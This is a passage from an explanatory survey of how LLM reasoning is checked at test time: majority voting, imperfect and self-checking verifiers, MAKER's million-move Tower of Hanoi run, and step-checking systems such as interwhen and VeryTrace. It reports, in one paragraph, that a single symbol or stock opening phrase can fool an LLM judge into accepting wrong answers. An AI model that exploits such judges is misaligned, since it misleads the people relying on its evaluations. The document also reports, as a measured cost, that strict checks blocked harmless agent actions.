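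| Problem | Single answer | Most common of 15 | Sound checker, up to 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 6 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 14 | 40 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 42 | 68 |
| Disguised Blocks World | 4 | 4 | 9 |

GPT-4 often produced a right answer that the vote then passed over. The same thing happened when GPT-4o voted on the ZebraLogic grids.

Voting picks the answer a model gives most often, so more votes help only if that answer is right. If 20 percent of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer reaches 10 percent, the right one will almost certainly win a large vote. If instead 30 percent give the same wrong answer, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. Voting also works badly when a problem has many valid solutions, because right answers can split the vote. In graph colouring, for example, swapping two colours throughout a valid colouring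 gives another valid colouring, which may be why voting did not help there.

### When the checker makes mistakes

A checker doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, but its mistakes limit what more attempts can achieve. Let *a* be the share of attempts that are right, *r* the share of right answers that the checker accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

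ar / (ar + (1 − a)f)

If 20 percent of attempts are right and the checker accepts every right answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.04), or 83 percent. Making more attempts doesn't change this share and only raises the chance that the checker accepts something.

| Attempts allowed | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
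|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 76% |
| 10 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 25 | 83% | 17% | 0.1% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this limit matters in practice. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and 50 per task on a similar set called MBPP. They used each set's original tests as the imperfect checker and a much larger collection of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

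Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set of tests more often. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that was accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though they subtracted nothing for making more attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. In the example above, accepted answers are right five times as often as they are wrong, so a penalty of more than 5 would make it better not to answer.

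Extra attempts can do harm when easy and hard problems are mixed. The formula alone doesn't show this, since it gives the same 83 percent for every attempt. Suppose half the puzzles are like the one above, and only 1 percent of attempts at the other half are right. After one attempt at each puzzle, 70 percent of the accepted answers are right, because most of them come from the easier half. With unlimited attempts, the checker eventually accepts an answer for every puzzle, and only 50 percent of those answers are right. The programming tasks had this kind of split, with many very easy tasks and many very hard ones.

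The exact numbers apply to those tasks and tests. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and for some models, such as the Code Llama family, the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was low. But the limit applies to any checker that accepts some wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers, which are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. If such a checker wrongly rejects a right answer, the model can try again.

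Later work has refined this result. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, methods that use verification scale better than methods that don't. The proof doesn't rule out a ceiling on accuracy. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) credits Dorner and colleagues with working out how a checker's error rates affect the trade-off between accuracy and computation, and adds the effect of how well the model's attempts cover the good answers.

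*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) varies the strength of the checker, using artificial checkers that reject about 25, 50 or 75 percent of wrong programs. If these checkers accepted every right program and 20 percent of attempts were right, about 25, 33 and 50 percent of accepted programs would be right, respectively, so even the strongest checker would accept about as many wrong programs as right ones.

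Many systems use a language model as the checker. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such checkers, reports that they tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. If 20 percent of attempts were right, 38 percent of the answers it accepted would be right. A specialised scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones, so 88 percent of its accepted answers would be right under the same assumption. The strict checker is therefore better for a system that can make more attempts. The two sets of error rates come from different test data, so the comparison is only an illustration.

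The same review reports that answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase can fool a language model acting as a judge. Such answers raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B, but only to 6.0 percent for OpenAI's o1. A system that makes more attempts is more likely to produce an answer that happens to exploit such a weakness.

### Choosing the most confident answer

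A model's own probabilities can be used in place of a checker, with little extra computation. The model is in a sense confident when it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step, so one can pick the attempt with the highest average confidence. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that this method often fails on hard problems.

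Across a set of programming problems, right answers from GPT-OSS-120B had higher average confidence scores than wrong ones. But on the problems that the model solved less than 20 percent of the time, wrong answers averaged higher (9.03) than right ones (8.79). The wrong answers also included more extreme scores, so picking the answer with the highest score tends to select a wrong one.

On HMMT, a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 76.5 percent per attempt. Choosing the most confident of 64 attempts lowered its score to 68.0 percent. The same method raised a smaller model's score on the programming problems from 47.8 to 54.9 percent, so confidence can help select better answers, but not reliably.

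Kong and colleagues suggest that an attempt that is confident from the start has often settled on one approach too early. They propose a score that rewards confidence at the end of the reasoning and penalises it near the beginning:

S = C(final) − αC(initial)

Here C is the average confidence over a stretch of tokens. The main experiments set α to 3. With this score, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 65.7 to 69.7 percent on the programming problems, and GPT-OSS-20B rose from 76.5 to as much as 80.7 percent on HMMT.

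These gains are real and come from selection alone, without a checker. But on the hardest third of the programming problems, GPT-OSS-120B got only 17.2 percent right with the new score, compared with 13.4 percent when choosing by average confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer to a hard problem, the new score ranks the right one higher about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The experiments included no puzzles, but the score does not depend on a problem's rules, so it can rank an illegal answer that follows the preferred pattern above a legal one.

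### Models that check their own answers

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Checking a graph colouring only requires looking at each connection, while finding a valid colouring may take a long search. This suggests that a model could catch its own mistakes, and Stechly and colleagues tested the idea on the same four kinds of problem.

GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged it in a separate call. If it rejected the answer, the system added the criticism to the prompt and asked for another answer, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and GPT-4's error rates as a judge.

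| Problem | Single answer | With self-checking | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 95.8 | 6.5 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 55 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Disguised Blocks World | 4 | 0 | 97.1 | 0.5 |

Self-checking helped in Blocks World but made results worse in the other three. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly all its right answers, then produced worse ones until it ran out of rounds. It judged 72.4 percent of the colourings correctly, but a checker that rejected every colouring would have been correct on 76.4 percent, the share that were invalid.

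In the Game of 24, the main danger is that GPT-4 accepts wrong answers. If 5 percent of attempts are right and GPT-4 misjudges answers at the rates in the table, only about 29 percent of the answers it accepts are right.

Accuracy rose on all four kinds of problem when a sound checker, rather than GPT-4, checked the answers. Detailed feedback usually added little, and repeating the question without feedback worked about as well on three of the four. In Blocks World, accuracy was 87 percent when the feedback identified the first error, compared with 60 percent when it indicated only that the plan was wrong.

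GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. Reasoning models recheck their work without being asked. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how often these rechecks correct anything. They used GPT-5 to label the steps in four open-weight reasoning models' solutions to mathematics problems. About 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks only confirmed an earlier result.

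That figure doesn't show that the checks are bad, because if 90 percent of the intermediate results are right, a perfect checker will confirm 90 percent of them. Judging the checks would require knowing how many of the wrong results the models caught, which Long and colleagues' figures don't show. In their second, more informative experiment, they interrupted rechecks that seemed unnecessary based on similar past cases. This cut token use by up to 20.3 percent and kept accuracy about the same, so many of the rechecks were evidently not preventing errors in the final answer.

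*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined what two open-weight models did after reaching an answer. DeepSeek-R1's checking fixed five failed answers, but only by correcting their formatting. QwQ's checking fixed no wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. The checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning, so they were likely to repeat its mistakes.

Other studies also suggest that models overlook the kinds of errors they make themselves. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that as models get stronger, they become less effective at checking their own answers and more effective at checking those of models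 from other families. Using a different model as the judge is therefore a sensible precaution.

Self-checking can also improve. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that after training on that task, even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately and needed fewer tokens to solve a problem. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) improved the judging with finer scores, repeated evaluations and separate criteria.

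Repeating a check is a good use of computation if the errors are independent. If two independent checks each accept 5 percent of wrong answers, only 0.25 percent will pass both. In the earlier example, this would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 83 to 99 percent. But if the second check accepts the same wrong answers as the first, the share stays at 83 percent.

### A million moves without an error

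The best evidence that voting can replace checking comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, which has no special training for long reasoning.

MAKER asks the model for one move at a time rather than the whole solution. Each call contains the rules, a strategy that determines the next move, the previous move and the current position. The model returns one move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer leads every other by three votes, then uses the winning position as the start of the next step. It discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.

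Why a small lead is so effective follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that all wrong votes name the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for the right one. Voting stops when one answer leads by *k*. If the right answer wins after the wrong one has received *w* votes, it has *w* + *k* votes itself. Any particular order of those votes has probability

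p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

(1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w

Dividing the first by the second gives (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever the value of *w*. The right answer's total chance of winning is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times the wrong answer's. Since the two chances add up to 1, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

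A solution of *s* moves succeeds only if the right answer wins the vote on every move, so its chance of success is this probability raised to the power *s*. Errors still compound over a long answer, but voting lowers the error rate on each move. The table applies the formula to all 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 votes | practically 0% | practically 0% | 35% |
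| 3 votes | practically 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | practically 0% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 6 votes | 14% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 votes | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With a step accuracy of 0.99, a lead of three takes about three votes per move on average, and a lead of six takes about six. Doubling the computation in this way cuts the chance of failure from 66 percent to about one in a million. The lead needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer puzzles need only slightly more votes per move.

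Splitting the task into single moves is essential. If each call had to produce many moves, two responses would count as the same answer only if they agreed on every move. With a step accuracy of 0.99, the cost per move would be about 2.7 times that of single-move calls for calls of 100 moves, and about 23,000 times for calls of 1,000.

The prompt gave the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry out a procedure, not whether it could find one. It was also a single run, and one success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent. The voting records are better evidence of the system's reliability, because the number of undecided moves fell about as quickly as the theory predicts.

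The formula also assumes that all steps are about equally easy. Before the full run, the team tried GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. This supports the assumption, but only weakly. At an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the two runs could have no errors in common even if up to a quarter of them were repeatable.

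Some errors did repeat in the full run. If every step had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. This happened on many more steps when the system accepted long responses and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted responses removed some of these shared errors, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest that doing so may be critical for long tasks.

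### When errors concentrate on a few moves

Pushkin and Abbé tested this kind of voting on Checker Jumping, where some moves are harder than others. As in MAKER, a move had to lead by three votes to be accepted. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, there were a few moves that o4-mini got wrong more than half the time.

Voting cannot correct such a move if the wrong votes agree, and collecting more votes, the usual remedy, makes failure more likely. With *p* = 0.4, the formula gives the right answer a 23 percent chance of winning when the required lead is three votes and less than 2 percent when it is ten.

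An average error rate can hide this. Suppose a puzzle has 194 moves that the model always gets right and one that it gets wrong 60 percent of the time. The average error rate is only 0.3 percent. The formula, applied to that average with a lead of three votes, predicts success more than 99.99 percent of the time, but the true success rate is 23 percent.

When the first votes on a move disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's LEAD method takes a second vote among eight-move predictions. Some of these start from the current position. Others start from the previous position and count only if they agree with the move already made. The table gives o4-mini's success rates in percent.

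| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |

LEAD works because a move that is hard from one starting point may be easy from another. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50 percent of the time when asked for it directly. It got the same move right 74 percent of the time when it started one move earlier and worked forward, and 100 percent of the time when it started two moves earlier. In this case, a slightly longer chain of reasoning corrected an error that repeated short calls did not.

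With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7.0 million tokens per solution with LEAD, compared with 1.5 million with ordinary voting. But the extra tokens alone don't explain the improvement. When Pushkin and Abbé kept the longer predictions but stopped combining those from different starting points, success with 13 checkers fell to zero.

Another weakness of LEAD is that it accepts a unanimous first vote without further checking. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95 percent of the time, 17 votes will all agree on it 42 percent of the time, and 70 votes about 3 percent of the time. On GPT-5.2's largest puzzle, with 17 checkers of each colour, false agreement was so common that the researchers raised the number of first votes from 17 to 70. This gave an 80 percent success rate and used about 43.5 million tokens per solution, or roughly 135,000 per move. If the model always gave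 the same wrong answer to the direct question, adding more first votes would not reveal the error.

Most of o4-mini's errors in Checker Jumping came from recording the new position, not from choosing the move. On two of its hardest moves, it typically dropped one checker from a long row of the same colour, which left the board a cell too short. A program that counts the cells would catch that mistake.

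MAKER includes a check of this kind. Its format test requires every disk from 1 to 20 to appear exactly once in the new position, but doesn't test whether the move is legal. The voting that Pushkin and Abbé compared with LEAD had no such check, so its failure doesn't prove that MAKER would fail on the same puzzle. But if counting the checkers made voting succeed, that success would depend partly on an external check of the rules.

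### Failure as rare as desired

Extra computation can make the failure rate arbitrarily low through either voting or repeated checking, if certain conditions hold. For voting, the right answer must be more likely than any single wrong one at every step, and the votes must be independent. With several possible wrong answers, the right answer's probability *p* can be below one half. For repeated checking, each check must have some chance of catching any given wrong answer, independently of earlier checks, and losing some right answers must be acceptable.

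These conditions must hold in every position the model will meet, and they are hard to confirm in advance. MAKER's trial of 10,000 steps covered less than 1 percent of the full solution. If the model usually gave the same wrong answer in one of the million positions, the trial would have missed that position more than 99 percent of the time, and the full run would probably have failed. Testing every position would show whether the conditions hold for that puzzle, but it would require a way to tell right moves from wrong ones, which voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

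Even when the conditions hold, the formula stays below 1 for any finite number of votes unless *p* is 1, so voting alone gives no guarantee. The system can't tell a wrong move that wins a vote from a right one, so it would pass the wrong move on without warning.

MAKER's slowest step, number 10,241, took 18 votes. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Two wrong answers instead moved disk 13 onto the peg where disk 2 was on top, because the model had read that peg's list from the wrong end and taken disk 14 for the top disk. Both answers made the same illegal move but recorded the result differently, so their votes were counted separately. Both also passed the format test, since no disk was missing. The right answer won, but a program that compared disk 13 with disk 2 would have rejected the illegal move the first time it appeared.

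## What does checking every state transition guarantee?

A program that checks each move before releasing it can guarantee that no released sequence breaks a rule, even if the model proposing the moves is poor. This guarantee depends on four assumptions about the program and the system around it, and it does not cover whether the puzzle gets solved.

### A checker for the Tower of Hanoi

The program below plays the Tower of Hanoi with three disks and takes its moves from a language model. Disk 1 is the smallest, and each list gives a peg's disks from bottom to top.

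```
1  pegs: A = [3, 2, 1], B = [], C = []
2  repeat until C = [3, 2, 1] or the budget runs out:
3      ask the model for a move: disk d, from peg s, to peg t
4      reject it unless s and t are two different pegs
5      reject it unless d is the top disk on s
6      reject it if t has a smaller disk on top
7      take d off s and put it on t
8      release the move
```

A rejection sends the program back to line 2 and leaves the pegs as they were.

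Line 1 stores the true state, which comes from the puzzle, not from the model. At line 3 the model only proposes a move, and the program ignores anything it also writes about where the disks are. Line 4 rejects a "move" that lifts a disk and puts it back on the same peg. Utsho and colleagues omit this test from their printed Hanoi program, which therefore accepts such moves. Their definition of a move excludes them, but accepting them does no harm because the position stays the same. Line 5 rejects a move if the disk is not where the model's proposal places it, and line 6 enforces the size rule. Only a move that passes all three tests changes the pegs and leaves the system.

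Suppose the model first moves disk 1 from A to C. The program accepts the move, and the pegs become A = [3, 2], B = [], C = [1]. The model then tries to move disk 2 from A to C, and line 6 rejects the move because disk 1 is there. If the model wrongly treats disk 1 as being on B and tries to move it from there, line 5 rejects that move too. Neither rejected move changes the pegs, so the program checks the next move against the true position.

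### Why no released sequence breaks a rule

The proof is by induction: a claim holds at the start, and each step preserves it. It needs four premises.

- The stored state matches the real starting position, and that position is legal.
- The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts a move only if the rules allow it in the stored state.
- After accepting a move, the program changes the stored state to exactly the state that the move produces, and nothing else changes it.
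- Only accepted moves leave the system, and they leave in the order in which the program accepted them.

The claim is that after any number *k* of released moves, all *k* were legal and the stored state is the true position. When *k* is 0, no moves have been released and the stored state is the starting position, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds after *k* moves, with the puzzle in state sₖ. Rejected proposals change nothing. When the program accepts a move aₖ₊₁, soundness gives V(sₖ, aₖ₊₁) = 1, so the move is legal in the true position. The exact update then gives sₖ₊₁ = T(sₖ, aₖ₊₁), so the stored state is still the true position and the claim holds after *k* + 1 moves. By induction, it holds for every *k*.

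This guarantee does not depend on the model's step accuracy. If nothing removes errors, the chance of getting all L moves right falls as p^L, where p is the accuracy per step. Here, the checker rejects every illegal move, so the guarantee is the same for a million moves as for three, and would hold even if a program proposed moves at random.

### Legal moves that never reach the goal

Checking every state transition guarantees that each move is legal, but not that the moves reach the goal. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model could move disk 1 back and forth between pegs A and B forever without breaking a rule. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns, and the copies looped through legal moves without reaching the goal. If a system releases its list of checked moves only once the stored state is a goal state, any list it releases is a valid solution, but it may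 never release one.

The proof also doesn't show that the search ends. The model may propose the same illegal move repeatedly, and only the budget in line 2 stops the loop. Guaranteeing a solution requires a systematic search of the positions. Ten disks have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 legal positions, so a short program that tries every legal move and records the positions it has visited will always find the goal, without a language model.

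A system can't always hold its moves back. In Checker Jumping, two legal moves can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a system that releases moves one by one will already have released them. An agent that has sent an email or moved a robot's arm has likewise already acted.

### Checking finished answers

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes this division of labour in general form. A language model proposes a complete plan, and programs called critics test it. Hard critics check correctness, while soft critics judge matters such as style and may be language models. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller sends feedback to the model, which tries again. The feedback can be a simple rejection, one error or a full list of errors.

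The system guarantees whatever the hard critics guarantee, but it can find a solution only if the model proposes one. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), a later paper on the same framework, also attributes the guarantees to the critics and success in finding a solution to the model.

Kambhampati's team used VAL, a program that tests a plan against a formal description of the available actions. Within 15 rounds of feedback, the system solved 82 percent of problems in Blocks World and 70 percent in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. It solved only about 10 percent in a version of Blocks World with disguised names. In all three domains, every plan the system returned was correct according to the formal description, so the guarantee did not depend on how many problems it solved.

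The paper's other claim, that language models cannot plan by themselves, has held up less well. It was based on results from models such as GPT-4, whose plans worked about 12 percent of the time. The argument for using the critics doesn't depend on this claim, because even a model that is right 99 percent of the time doesn't guarantee that any given plan is correct.

Replaying a complete list of moves from the start gives the same assurance of legality as testing each move before release, but it can require far more proposed moves. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, all its errors are illegal moves, and each retry is independent. With move-by-move checking, a ten-disk puzzle takes about 1,033 proposals for 1,023 moves. If the program checks only complete lists and the model starts again after each failure, about one list in 29,000 passes, so a solution takes about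 30 million proposed moves. If the program also reports where the first error is, the model can keep the moves before it, which narrows this gap a great deal.

### Checking the reasoning while the model writes it

If a sound program checks the submitted answer, any answer it accepts is legal, and checking the reasoning as well doesn't strengthen that guarantee. Checking the reasoning can still catch a mistake before the model generates thousands of tokens that depend on it.

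This is the aim of *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system first released in February and later revised. It lets a model reason freely and looks in on it at intervals (on puzzles, after every 40 paragraph breaks). Each time, it forks the run. The main copy keeps reasoning, while the other is prompted to write out its progress so far. In the Game of 24, for example, the prompt starts a sentence about the expression found so far, and the model completes it with the expression. A program then tests the result.

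If the test finds a violation, the system deletes everything the main copy has written since the fork, inserts a description of the error and lets the model continue. After five failed corrections, the system answers "No solution". Before an agent changes something in the outside world, the system makes it wait for the check.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B, an open-weight reasoning model. The last column compares the tokens used with those of the model working alone.

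| Task | What the program tests | Alone | With interwhen | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | Each number used once, total of 24 | 95.0% | 97.2% | 62% |
| Maze questions | No step through a wall, turns counted correctly | 88.5% | 97.7% | 133% |
| Map questions | No claim contradicts the description | 74.7% | 84.7% | 153% |
| Very large logic grids | No entry contradicts a clue | 79.2% | 92.2% | 103% |
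| Writing code in Lean | The code compiles | 56.1% | 71.6% | 134% |
| Telecom customer service | Company policy and added rules | 32.2% | 87.7% | 97% |

The Game of 24 took fewer tokens because the system stops the model as soon as it writes a correct expression. Stronger models sometimes gained less. For example, GPT-5.4's score on a set of travel-booking tasks rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 percent.

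Bhat and colleagues also tested a version that applied the same programs only to finished answers, and allowed both versions up to four attempts. In the Game of 24, where a program can test an answer exactly, both versions reached 99.5 percent. Checking during the reasoning used 69 percent of the usual tokens, while checking afterwards used 106 percent. On the maze questions, checking during the reasoning reached 97.9 percent, compared with 88.8 percent for checking afterwards.

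In the maze task, checking the reasoning helped more because of what was checked than when. A maze answer is a letter from A to D, with no moves to test, while the reasoning includes the moves. Token use stayed at 100 percent however many attempts the system allowed, so the answer check almost never triggered another attempt, although about one answer in nine was wrong.

### Robot plans and translated reasoning

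In October 2026, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, applied a similar method to planning for robots. Their system looks in when the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". A fork of the model writes down the plan so far, and VAL sorts it into one of three classes:

- If the plan is valid, the system stops and returns it.
- If the plan breaks no rule but hasn't reached the goal, the model continues.
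- If a step breaks a rule, the model gets a description of the error. After the same kind of error at three checks in a row, the system tells it to rethink the whole plan.

Stopping early matters because a model can find a right answer and then abandon it. The 32-billion-parameter model failed on 32 of 100 problems about operating a lift, and in 27 of those failures it had already written a valid plan. Across all 500 problems, stopping at the first valid plan raised its success rate from 82.8 to 88.6 percent without any feedback.

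| Method | 14B model | 32B model | Tokens, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 54.8% | 82.8% | 1,955 |
| Feedback on finished plans, up to three rounds | 83.2% | 92.6% | 2,290 |
| SafeInferCom | 78.2% | 93.2% | 2,337 |
| Both | 90.8% | 98.4% | 2,119 |

For the smaller model, feedback on finished plans worked better than intervening during the reasoning, so earlier checking is not always better. Combining the two worked best for both models.

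*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, June 2026) checks the reasoning as well as the answer. A language model translates the finished reasoning into a small formal language, in which each step must name the earlier steps it relies on. Calculations become expressions that a program can run, so if a step multiplies 2 by 15 and records 35, the program reports the error and its location. The program also tests any constraint that the translation expresses as a formula, such as a square that a robot may not enter. A language model judges the remaining steps, one at a time.

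A translator that has seen a faulty argument might leave out the constraint that the argument breaks. VeryTrace therefore has a model extract the constraints from the question alone, before the translator reads the reasoning.

VeryTrace raised success on 300 robot navigation tasks from 60.3 to 89.3 percent with Qwen3-80B-Thinking in every role. A method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions reached 70.0 percent on the same tasks. On the 2025 AIME, VeryTrace raised the score from 83.3 to 90.0 percent, or two more problems out of 30. The navigation gain is large, but neither gain comes with a guarantee, because language models do the translating and part of the judging.

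### How the guarantee fails

The induction proof cannot be wrong about a system that meets its premises. Real systems break them in several ways.

A program that checks the wrong state can approve an illegal move. In interwhen's maze runs, the fork misreported 5 of about 12,000 states. If such errors occur at random, there is a 34 percent chance of at least one in 1,000 states. In 15 other cases the fork returned nothing. When that happens, the program reports "unknown" and the model continues unchecked. A system that must never release a violation would have to treat "unknown" as a rejection.

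SafeInferCom misreads far more often, but its misreadings do less damage. The extracted plan matched the plan in the model's reasoning at only 87.5 percent of the 128 points that the researchers checked by hand. But the system returns the same plan that VAL approved, even if the plan in the reasoning was different. A misreading can therefore waste time or trigger a misleading correction, but it can't make VAL approve an invalid plan. An error in the starting position is more serious. In a demonstration with a robot arm, a vision model worked out from a photograph where the blocks were. If it misplaces a block, VAL checks the plan against the wrong arrangement and can approve one that is invalid for the real blocks. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the description that the checker receives.

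Letting code track the state avoids most of this trouble. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared code with a language model at predicting states in three small simulations, one of them a software team's backlog. Code that a model wrote once, and that passed a set of tests, predicted all 24 runs of 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted each next state itself completed none.

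The rules a checker enforces can also be incomplete. In the telecom tasks, a program built from the written policy alone raised success only from 32.2 to 42.1 percent. The researchers read runs on ten training tasks and found requirements that the policy left out. For instance, the policy allowed an agent to add at most 2 gigabytes of data to a customer's plan, but the test required exactly 2. Adding such rules raised success to 71.1 percent. The rest of the gain came from a small model that listed the actions each request needed.

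Tests can fail to catch rules that are coded incorrectly, as well as rules that are left out. When Schwoebel and colleagues had a weak 3-billion-parameter model write the simulation code, every program passed their acceptance tests, but none followed the intended rules exactly. The tests checked only that the code ran and met a few declared conditions, such as a quantity never going below zero.

VeryTrace violates the premise that the system returns only accepted output. Its published procedure allows five repairs and returns the answer from the fifth without checking it, labelled "Verified answer". Checking that answer too, and returning nothing if it failed, would close this particular gap.

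### An illegal jump that a published checker accepts

Utsho and colleagues' program for Checker Jumping checks whether the jumped cell is occupied, but not whether it holds a piece of the other colour. The occupancy check can never reject a move, because the board has only one empty cell and the program has already confirmed that the piece lands there.

Take two pieces of each colour, in cells numbered 0 to 4:

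```
R R _ B B
```

Let the leftmost red piece jump from cell 0 to cell 2. Both cells are on the board, cell 0 holds a red piece and cell 2 is empty. The piece moves to the right, it moves two cells, and cell 1 is occupied. The program accepts the move, although the piece has jumped over its own colour:

```
_ R R B B
```

No piece can move now. Only a blue piece could move left into the empty cell, and red pieces occupy both cells it could come from.

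Such a jump makes the puzzle unsolvable on a board of any size. The empty cell can never legally pass from the left of two adjacent red pieces to their right, because a blue piece would have to jump over both. Suppose a red piece jumps over another red. Just before the jump, the empty cell is to the right of both reds. It must have been on that side since the start, so no blue piece has got past them. Just after the jump, the empty cell is to their left and every blue piece is to their right, so the blue pieces can never get past them. The same argument, with left and right swapped, applies when a blue piece jumps over another blue.

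The program also tests whether the final board is the goal, so it rejects every list that contains one of these jumps, and the flaw can't have inflated the scores on this puzzle. It would matter if someone used the same program to release moves one at a time, because the program would release the illegal jump before testing the final board. Requiring the cell in between to hold the other colour would fix the flaw.

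Other checkers test for less than the task requires, and this does affect the result. For the map questions, interwhen tests whether a claim contradicts the description. If the description says only that the school and the bank are both north of the park, the claim that the bank is north of the school passes, even though it doesn't follow from the description. For Lean code, interwhen tests whether the code compiles, but code that compiles can still do the wrong thing.

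### Proving that the checker is right

The rules of a business are not as easy to inspect as eight lines of Hanoi code. For these rules, Bhat and colleagues combined a language model's attempts with a different exact checker, Lean, the language mentioned above, which can also check mathematical proofs.

For each rule in a company's policy, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a formal statement of the rule, a program to enforce it, and a proof that the program accepts exactly what the statement allows. If Lean rejects the proof, the model tries again. Failed attempts don't weaken the result, because Lean checks every proof by the same standard.

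Kambhampati's team cites two earlier systems with the same design, FunSearch and AlphaGeometry. Each paired a specially trained model that guesses solutions with a symbolic program that tests them.

A Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that the statement means what it should. In one published example, about an online shop, the rule allows refunds to the original payment method or "a gift card", while the paper's summary of the policy says "an existing gift card". If the formal statement follows the shorter wording, Lean will accept a valid proof, and the resulting program will approve refunds to newly created cards.

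Bhat's team compared all 20 telecom rules with their formal statements by hand and found no mismatch. Comparing them is much less work than inspecting the programs, but it can't reveal an error in the policy itself, as with the 2 gigabytes of data. The proofs make the checkers trustworthy, but they don't make the agent better at its job. On the telecom tasks, agents with the proved checkers succeeded 83.8 percent of the time, slightly less than the 87.7 percent with ordinary programs that people had validated.

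### Rules that no program can test exactly

Many tasks have no exact checker to contradict a language model's verdict. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) observes that a sound checker can't feasibly be written for tasks that rest on tacit knowledge, and that this makes it easier to mistake a language model for a competent critic.

A system can still enforce the exact rules and treat the others as advice. For a travel plan, a program can add up the prices and compare them with the budget, while a model comments on whether the sights are varied enough. The system then guarantees only that the plan stays within budget.

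VeryTrace's results fit this division. It had a large advantage on navigation, but not on stories about family relations, where there is little to calculate. On those stories, it scored 70.0 percent with Qwen3-80B-Thinking, compared with 70.3 percent for the model's own checking questions.

Turning a vague rule into a strict program can also make an agent less helpful. In a test of agent safety, one instruction was to avoid calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, but "necessary" was not defined. With interwhen's checks, the agent's safety score rose from 48.8 to 72.3 percent. Its helpfulness score on requests it could have fulfilled safely fell from 98.2 to 89.3 percent, because the programs also blocked some harmless actions.

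### What checking and backtracking cost

Running the checks usually takes little compute. Checking a Hanoi move takes three comparisons, and generating the telecom checkers had a one-time cost of about two dollars. Most of the compute goes into the text that the model writes for the checker and into rewriting whatever the checker rejects.

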